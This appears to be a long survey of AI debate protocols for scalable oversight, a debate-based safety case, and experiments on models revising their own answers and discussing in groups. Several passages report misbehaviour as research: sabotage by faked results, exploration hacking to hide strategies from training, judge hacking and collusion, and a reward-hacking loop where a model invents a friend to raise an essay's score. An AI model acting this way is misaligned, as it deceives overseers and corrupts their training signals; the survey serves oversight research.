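The proof uses the known result that the answer to any PSPACE problem is "yes" exactly when a statement of this form is true: Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a second move such that, and so on, the judge finally decides for her. Such a statement means that Alice has a winning strategy in a debate.

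The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. One of the paper's examples counts the primes below an enormous number by repeatedly splitting the range. The judge only has to add, subtract and finally test whether one number is prime, but Bob has to know how many primes there are in ranges far too large for anyone to count. The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes it as "tempting" to conclude that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

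In theory, the honest debater's effort is a bigger problem than the judge's. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex tasks may need very little human judgement.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on experiments with human debaters and judges. They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy, *cross-examination*, saves a copy of the debater at the time of the statement. The opponent can question this copy, which does not know where the debate went next. With unlimited debaters, cross-examination even extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. But they found no remedy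 for the *obfuscated argument*, which has these features:

1. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false.
2. It has many steps, and a few wrong ones are enough to invalidate it.
3. It is too large for a search through the steps to find an error at reasonable cost.
4. Neither debater knows where the errors are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. The judge cannot tell it from a sound argument under dishonest attack.

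The last point makes the other four so damaging. A sound argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain an error somewhere. The honest debater may have no way to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a real error. Whether the argument is sound or not, the judge sees one debater who defends a complicated argument and another who objects to it but can't say where it fails. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every step of the unsound argument is correct too.

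Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A standard test quickly shows it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which one for any X could factor the number. They do not think this particular trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that a proof of the test is much easier to check than a search for factors.

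They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, because they constructed obfuscated arguments for every one they studied, and these looked like honest arguments. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has accumulated false but plausible claims to build on. Honest arguments were unwieldy too. One contained about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

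One analysis concludes that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with an argument short enough for the debaters to write out and have checked in full. That excludes a lot of expertise, because people can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from experience with similar cases and still be unable to write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

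### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, work within this limit and show how little computation debate can require. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The formal version uses cross-examination, and the judge does not have to read the rest of the transcript.

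The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Alice can no longer hide an error inside a step that nobody has expanded. To deny that RSA-2048 has factors, she would have to write a line for every candidate factor, which is impossible.

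A second protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When she excludes a study, she has to state the probability that a human rater would find such a flaw in it, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters. Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

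Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task, so the theorem requires a *Lipschitz* condition. If the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it stays constant if K does. But K can be as large as T for a task of T steps, and the protocol saves judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

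A constant number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the numbers in the published protocol work out to about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. Those numbers were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. It covers raters whose judgements vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when raters are consistently wrong about some questions. The protocol cannot help when a human-readable argument would be too long for the model to write.

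### Prover-estimator debate: put a probability on each part

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting a claim into parts, so that nobody has to write out the full argument. They give the two debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who only assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
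2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier figure was off in the direction Alice named, she gains on average. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they continue with that one for higher stakes.
5. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

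In the original recursive game, Bob loses if he cannot find the error, but here Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, and he wins if neither of them can find one. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The original claim then has probability 0, as it should, and each subclaim has a probability of 90%. Alice will most likely pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing.

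An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how fragile her argument is. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power limits her average reward to that same amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Against that Bob, Alice can therefore earn the full amount only by answering almost all questions correctly.

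An honest Alice must know the answers to all the subclaims that come up, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, one wrong answer can change it, so ρ is q. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability based on conditional probabilities.

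If every available argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice loses and the protocol rejects the claim. This makes debate less useful but doesn't make it accept more false claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by arguing that one should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and depends on each being exactly right.

The guarantee has considerable limitations. Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is roughly one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the last round, and training would have to detect a difference that small. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. The proof constructs Bob from Alice's strategy, so a Bob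 that beats one Alice may not beat another.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either pick a subclaim to continue with or show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses at once.

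Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers are correct and support her claim, and that a majority settles the question. If the majority is actually against her, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because checking one of the 66 at random would reveal a lie about a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single false one could change the result, and Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive.

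Li and colleagues show that this works for any rule that combines subclaims. If ρ is the limit on fragility, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches a lie in at least one debate in 64 on average, and over 200 debates he catches it about 96% of the time. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 99³, or almost a million, papers and pieces of evidence. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does.

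The saving disappears when an argument needs all its subclaims, as a mathematical proof normally does, because ρ then equals the number of subclaims at each level and the number of debates grows as fast as the tree. Bob can still win quickly if he knows where the error is, but the guarantee is for the case where he does not.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, requesting judgements but using no information about how people reach them. All earlier theory on debate treats judgement this way. Progress on fragile arguments will therefore require theorists to assume something about human judgement, such as how consistent a person's answers to related questions are.

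The black box is also a reason to have two debaters. Classical theorems show how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main ones fail when the computation queries a black box, and that competition between provers avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to use only one prover by extending efficient proofs to computations that query an oracle, the formal stand-in for human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, such proofs exist if the result survives errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers, which is again a form of stability, or if the oracle has a special algebraic structure.

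### From a theorem to a trained model

All these guarantees concern debaters who play well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a developer would have to show before a guarantee applied to an actual model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, for instance through faked results. The developer has to defend four claims:

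1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate does not rise much during deployment.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable damage with that many errors.

The first claim, about convergence, has three parts. Good debaters must exist within realistic computing limits, which can be proved. Training must have settled, which the developer can observe when further training brings little extra reward. The developer must also show that training has found an equilibrium of the whole game, rather than strategies that look best only compared with similar ones. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for this last part. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the equilibria of games small enough to write down as a table, but debate between language models is not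 such a game, and turning a model's intuitions into explicit arguments might require enormous trees.

Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, two debaters might never use a good counterargument that they do not want humans to know about. Reward would then level off just as it does at a real equilibrium. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap.

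The case for the second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every end point. Debate has to give nearly the same results as this procedure, a requirement that obfuscated arguments and stability both bear on. The imaginary procedure also has to produce the truth, and it might not, even with perfect debaters. A debater might define the same word differently in two subclaims, so that each looks fine to a judge who sees only one. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate has no such check.

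The human judgements at the end points also need to be good enough. Random errors should average out over training, but shared biases will not, and debaters trained to win will learn to exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this *judge hacking*. A model would probably imitate the human judge, and it would add its own errors and could collude with the debaters. Experiments on judge accuracy address only part of this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes its experiments as a test of a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness.

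The third and fourth claims limit where the argument applies. Debate and retraining continue throughout deployment, so if a model starts to behave differently, it soon faces the same incentives as before. This is acceptable only if the errors made in the meantime do little harm. A version of the model also debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps catch random mistakes, but a bias that misleads the judge once will probably do so every time. Both claims fail where a single error could be disastrous, and Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas for such cases.

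They do not believe anyone could currently make a strong safety argument along these lines, though they expect better techniques to help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, whereas much of the AI work constructs a justification once the system is developed and ready to deploy.

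## Experiments in which a model revises its own answers

Debate relies on an opponent to find a model's mistakes. Having the model find its own would take fewer resources, and many experiments have tested whether it can.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model for every role:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A second prompt asks the same model for feedback. Examples in the prompt show feedback that names a specific fault and a concrete remedy.
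3. A third prompt, which also contains all earlier answers and feedback, asks the model to rewrite the answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that the answer is good enough, up to a maximum of four times.

In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. After feedback that this is slow and a suggestion to use the formula N(N + 1)/2, it rewrites the program that way.

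Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. This average mixes different kinds of score. GPT-4's dialogue score rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but these figures are the shares of evaluators' preference votes for the original and revised replies. On a task where one sentence had to include 20 to 30 given concepts, ChatGPT's score rose from 44 to 67. On school mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points.

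ChatGPT's feedback explains the mathematics result. It was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, although a quarter of all its answers were wrong, so at least 19 of every 100 answers were wrong but received no criticism. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Bad feedback also caused most of the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined by hand in mathematics and programming. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misidentified where the error was in 33%. In only 6% did the model apply good feedback incorrectly. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. On the task with the given concepts, for example, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

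### What happened without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind soon questioned these gains in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They noticed that some earlier studies had used the known correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model got a question right. They ran the same kind of loop with and without this help on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

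| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Ground truth stops the loop | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The 89.7% is less impressive than it looks, because starting with GPT-3.5's answers and guessing blindly with the help of the answer key would give about 88%. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so someone who guessed among the remaining four, and used the answer key to know when to stop, would correct half of the wrong answers in two tries.

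Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. Accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and a prompt to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K in two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo only fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions, because Huang and colleagues tested every model except GPT-3.5 on samples of 200 questions or fewer. They also tried two other feedback prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and neither improved accuracy.

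Huang and colleagues found a different problem with the task of including given concepts in a sentence. The requirement was clearer in the feedback prompt in *Self-Refine* than in the first prompt, so part of the apparent correction came from giving the model better instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, ChatGPT scored 81.8 before any revision and 75.1 after it.

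### When revision works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the conflicting results up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and asked whether each experiment started from the best first answer its researchers could reasonably have obtained. An experiment that lets the model use a search engine only during revision fails this test, since the model could have searched before answering. An experiment that adds a code interpreter during revision passes, because the model has to write a program before the interpreter can run it.

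The survey "When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" (Kamoi et al., 2024) found no major study in which a model reliably corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions are tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic.

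Revision also works when a reliable outside source, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, supplies the feedback. Training the model to give feedback and revise worked in many tasks, but often took more than 100,000 training examples. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is getting good feedback, and that models can generally use it once they have it.

They also point out that a revision loop calls the model several times, so researchers should compare it with other ways of using the same amount of computation. The usual alternative is *self-consistency*, where the model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Many of the studies they reviewed made no such comparison.

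### Models trained to correct themselves

These early experiments prompted models that had not been trained specifically to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise its answers, using a method called SCoRe. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, without any outside feedback. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% before training. The share of answers it changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, so most of the benefit came from keeping right answers. In Yang and colleagues' terms, training mainly raised the confidence level.

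The model has to practise on its own current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with ordinary training on fixed pairs of wrong and right answers. Training on the fixed pairs worked almost as well as SCoRe on a test of repairing existing faulty programs. But when the model had to revise programs it had just written, it did worse than before the fixed-pair training, while SCoRe improved the second attempt by 12.2 points.

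Kamoi and colleagues note that this kind of training needs tasks whose answers are easy to score, so it still requires ground truth. A model trained this way may or may not apply the habit of revising its answers to questions that nobody can score.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to recognise its mistakes and try other strategies as it worked. Because such a model does much of its revising before it gives a first answer, further rounds have less to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods generally helped, especially with complex reasoning, but reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer. Asking a model to think step by step gave competitive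 accuracy with much less effort.

Extra rounds of revision can still reduce accuracy. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, gradually lost accuracy as it refined its answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving. According to the paper, errors in earlier drafts stay in the prompt and bias later reasoning towards similar errors. GPT-OSS-20B was among the most affected models, so other reasoning models probably decline less. Yang and colleagues' formula does not include this effect.

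One way to limit the damage is to combine the two approaches. *Refining Over Resampling* (August 2026) has a model refine several answers to the same question separately and then takes a vote. It finds that individual corrections are noisy, with many answers flipping from wrong to correct and many from correct to wrong. Voting suppresses the isolated flips to wrong answers and keeps improvements that several refined answers share.

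*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Revision without outside feedback beat ordinary prompting on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning problems and word games. The gains were most consistent on tasks that are easy to verify, much as Kamoi and colleagues would have predicted. Stronger models sometimes gained little, and weaker ones sometimes could not revise well.

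Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that a weaker model corrects a larger share of its errors than a stronger one. On 500 difficult school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. That is plausible, since the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them, so three more corrections would have erased the difference. More surprisingly, Li also reports that all the models became worse at correcting an error when they were told where it was.

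### When the text stops changing

A text's wording, like its accuracy, can settle over repeated rounds of revision. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each with the model's explicit reasoning switched off. In every round the model received the title and the latest version, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve all claims and numbers. They measured each edit by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two versions and dividing by the length of the longer one.

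At the model's default setting for randomness, the average edit closely followed this curve, where t is 0 for the first revision:

edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

On the curve, the first revision changes 6.6% of the text, and the next three change 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1%. The amount changed then levels off at 0.7%, with each round closing about 60% of the remaining gap to that level. Yang and colleagues' formula has the same shape but describes accuracy rather than the amount of text changed.

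Wu and colleagues defined an abstract as reaching a "soft fixed point" when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of the text and changed its length by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts reached one, after an average of 2.4 rounds at the default randomness setting and 1.4 with randomness set to zero. The model returned 94% of abstracts unchanged in at least one round at the default setting, and all of them at zero. In the last round, it returned only 56% unchanged at the default setting and 92% at zero, so some abstracts changed again after a round without edits. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 behaved similarly at zero randomness, so the pattern is less likely to depend on the style of recent papers.

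The prompt probably contributed to this stability, because it included instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. If the prompt had required a change in every round, the text might never have settled. The study also covers only short scientific abstracts and one main model.

The edits can shrink whether or not the abstracts are true. If an abstract claims 94% accuracy where the experiment found 49%, a model that follows the instructions perfectly will preserve the 94% through all ten rounds, and its edits will shrink just as they would for a correct abstract. Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare versions of ten abstracts. It chose the last version every time and gave full marks for technical fidelity. Fidelity here meant agreement with the original abstract, and the study did not check the abstracts against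 the experiments they describe.

### When the evaluator's score keeps rising

Users of a revision loop often have the model score each draft. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether people agree that the drafts improve when the model's scores rise. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. It usually arises during training, but in this experiment the model's parameters stayed fixed.

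The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy acted as author and rewrote it. This continued for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4. Three human annotators scored every version using the same criteria. Each annotator saw at most one version from each series, so they could not tell whether an essay was a first draft or a fifth.

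With GPT-3.5, the model judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher, and its scores levelled off near the top, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues show this gap in graphs but do not state its average size. Human and model scores rose together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first round, or even a decline.

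One published series of GPT-4 essays shows how this can happen. The judge gave an essay about happiness 9 or 10 on every criterion and commented that more personal examples would help. The author model then added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who had "learned to dance in the rain". The judge gave the new version 10 on every criterion and praised Lisa as a real-world example, although she was presumably invented, since the model was editing somebody else's essay.

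Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the same model score each essay without seeing the history of the exchange. With GPT-3.5, the fresh copy's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as judge. The inflation was clear when the author model and the judge model could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was no longer statistically significant when they could see different numbers of rounds. Pan and colleagues hypothesize that two copies with the same context misread the criteria in the same way, so the author model's changes get higher scores from a judge that shares its mistakes.

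Hiding the history from the judge therefore looks like an easy precaution. But the fresh copy did not influence the revisions, and its scores might also drift if the author revised to raise them. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less, and the human scores of its later essays rose. This suggests that the problem may shrink in stronger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

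### Outside evidence and a second opinion

A failed test gives the model information it did not have when it wrote its answer, while rereading the answer does not. This difference explains many of the conflicting results above.

Outside evidence can be as simple as an error message. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks, returning only the raw error message after each failed attempt. Assertion errors, where a program runs but does not satisfy a required condition, were the hardest to repair. The message shows that something is wrong, but the model still has to work out why. Whether repairing a program worked better than starting over depended on the model.

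Even perfect evidence does not guarantee a correction. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept their wrong answers despite targeted critiques that drew on the correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues were therefore somewhat too optimistic about how well models use good feedback.

A weak supervisor's objection counts as outside evidence even when the supervisor is often wrong, as long as its mistakes differ from the strong model's. Kamoi and colleagues liken a small model trained to criticise a larger one to an external tool. In the coat example, a calculator would supply outside evidence, and so might a shopkeeper who has made the same mistake before, but asking the model whether it is sure would not.

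## Experiments in which several models discuss and vote

Another model's answer can also serve as outside evidence, and multi-agent debate relies on this. But a vote among independent answers already improves accuracy, so the experiments have to separate the effect of discussion from that of voting. In most experiments, discussion adds little, and it often lowers accuracy.

### The original protocol

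The standard version comes from Du and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several *agents*, usually copies of one model, each answer the question and explain their reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the others' responses and its own. The prompt tells it to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice and to give an updated answer.
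3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
4. The most common final answer wins.

No agent has to defend a position, so the procedure is more like a discussion than a debate. Du and colleagues reported that it beat both a single model and a vote without discussion, and other groups soon reported similar gains.

Some of this early advantage may have come from how researchers extracted final answers from the models' responses. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with two extraction methods. With the method of Du and colleagues, two rounds of discussion reached 75% and a plain vote 67%. When the agents had to state their final answer in a fixed format, discussion reached 89% and the vote 94%. The older method had missed many right answers, and it missed more of them without discussion. This is one model on one benchmark, so it does not explain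 all the early results.

### Discussion against a plain vote

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. Five were arithmetic, GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, and the professional medicine and formal logic questions from MMLU. In the sixth, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in the seventh it picks the more helpful and harmless of two assistant replies. The discussion lasted two, three or five rounds and took one of three forms: each copy read every other copy's answer, each copy read only some of the others' answers, or a central agent combined all the answers into a new one.

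| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| All read all, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| All read all, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| All read all, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each reads some, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Each reads some, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

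The plain vote had the best average for both models. It also needed the fewest responses of any method with five agents, using five where two rounds of discussion used fifteen.

For Qwen, though, the vote's lead over discussion depends on the 100 arithmetic questions. A single agent answered 81% of them correctly, the vote 99%, and the agents after two rounds of discussion 76%. Agents that make calculation errors seldom reach the same wrong number, so a vote removes most of the errors. Without the arithmetic set, the vote averages 73.2% and two rounds of discussion 73.4%. Five rounds still score lower than the vote, at 71.1%. For Llama, the vote still leads two rounds of discussion by 2.5 points without the arithmetic set.

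Choi and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on two of the benchmarks and a group of three GPT-4 agents on four. When all the agents read one another's answers, discussion and the plain vote scored within two points of each other in every test.

Results for discussion are slightly better in *M3MAD-Bench*, a broader comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). It compares three agents using the protocol of Du and colleagues with a vote among five independent answers. Averaged over seven text benchmarks, discussion scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for four of five models. However, it used more computation, since three agents who answer and revise write at least six responses and also read one another's. A design in which one agent had to argue against the other did worse than a single agent for all five models, and with Llama-3.1-8B the average fell from 51.0% to 38.2%.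 Extra rounds brought little benefit, but increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy on MATH from 53.4% to 56.6%. Voting also improves with a larger group, so this gain may not come from the discussion.

### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of an agent. The agent holds a count for each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. When it reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one to each answer's count for every agent that gave that answer.

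Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right and two are wrong. Adding these to an agent's starting counts gives expected counts of 6 and 4 after one round, so its expected belief in the right answer is still 0.6.

The same holds for any numbers. If an agent's counts add up to A, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads N answers that are each right with probability p, then

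expected new belief = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

Belief is therefore a martingale, like the accuracy of training labels when corrections and new errors balance. In any single discussion it can still move a long way:

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |

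Discussion moves all the agents towards the truth or away from it, depending on how accurate their first answers happen to be. Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy. At least three of the five first answers are right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one agent. A vote after one round of discussion is right slightly less often, 67% of the time, because the agents have all moved in the same direction and make more of their mistakes together.

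Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided the right answer is the most probable one, even if its probability is well below half. But with probabilities of 40% for the right answer and 30% for each of two wrong ones, their guarantee applies only to groups of more than 300 agents. If a wrong answer is the most probable, a larger group makes the vote less accurate.

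The martingale theorem assumes a symmetry condition, that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, and for an agent that reads only its own earlier answers, as in self-refinement. It fails for a ring of four agents that each read only themselves and their two neighbours. If only one of the four gives the right answer at first, the agent opposite never sees that answer and ends up with a lower belief in it than the other three.

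More importantly, the agents in this model only count answers. They never examine an argument and find a wrong step, which discussion is supposed to make possible. The theorem shows that counting other agents' answers gains nothing on average, but whether real models do more than count is an empirical question.

To test the theorem directly, Choi and colleagues took agents partway through a discussion of the formal logic questions and ran the next round five times. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 points in any of six such tests, which fits the theorem well. They also describe the agents' average accuracy over whole discussions as essentially flat, but in their own figures the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell between the first and fifth rounds, from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on GSM8K.

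The largest drop seems to come before these figures begin. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but the arithmetic series starts at 54%, apparently because its first entry already follows one exchange of answers. On GSM8K the corresponding drop is from 87% to 77%. If expected accuracy stayed flat during debate, we would expect neither this drop nor the later decline. On the medical and common-sense questions, accuracy instead rose by one or two points. So the models did more than count answers, but on calculations this lowered their accuracy. One possible reason is the effect reported in *Contextual Drag*, where errors already in the prompt lead a model to make similar ones.

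### How errors spread through a group

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied discussion among agents that differ in ability. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. Working alone on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%.

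| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| One of each | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 65.8 | 58.8 |
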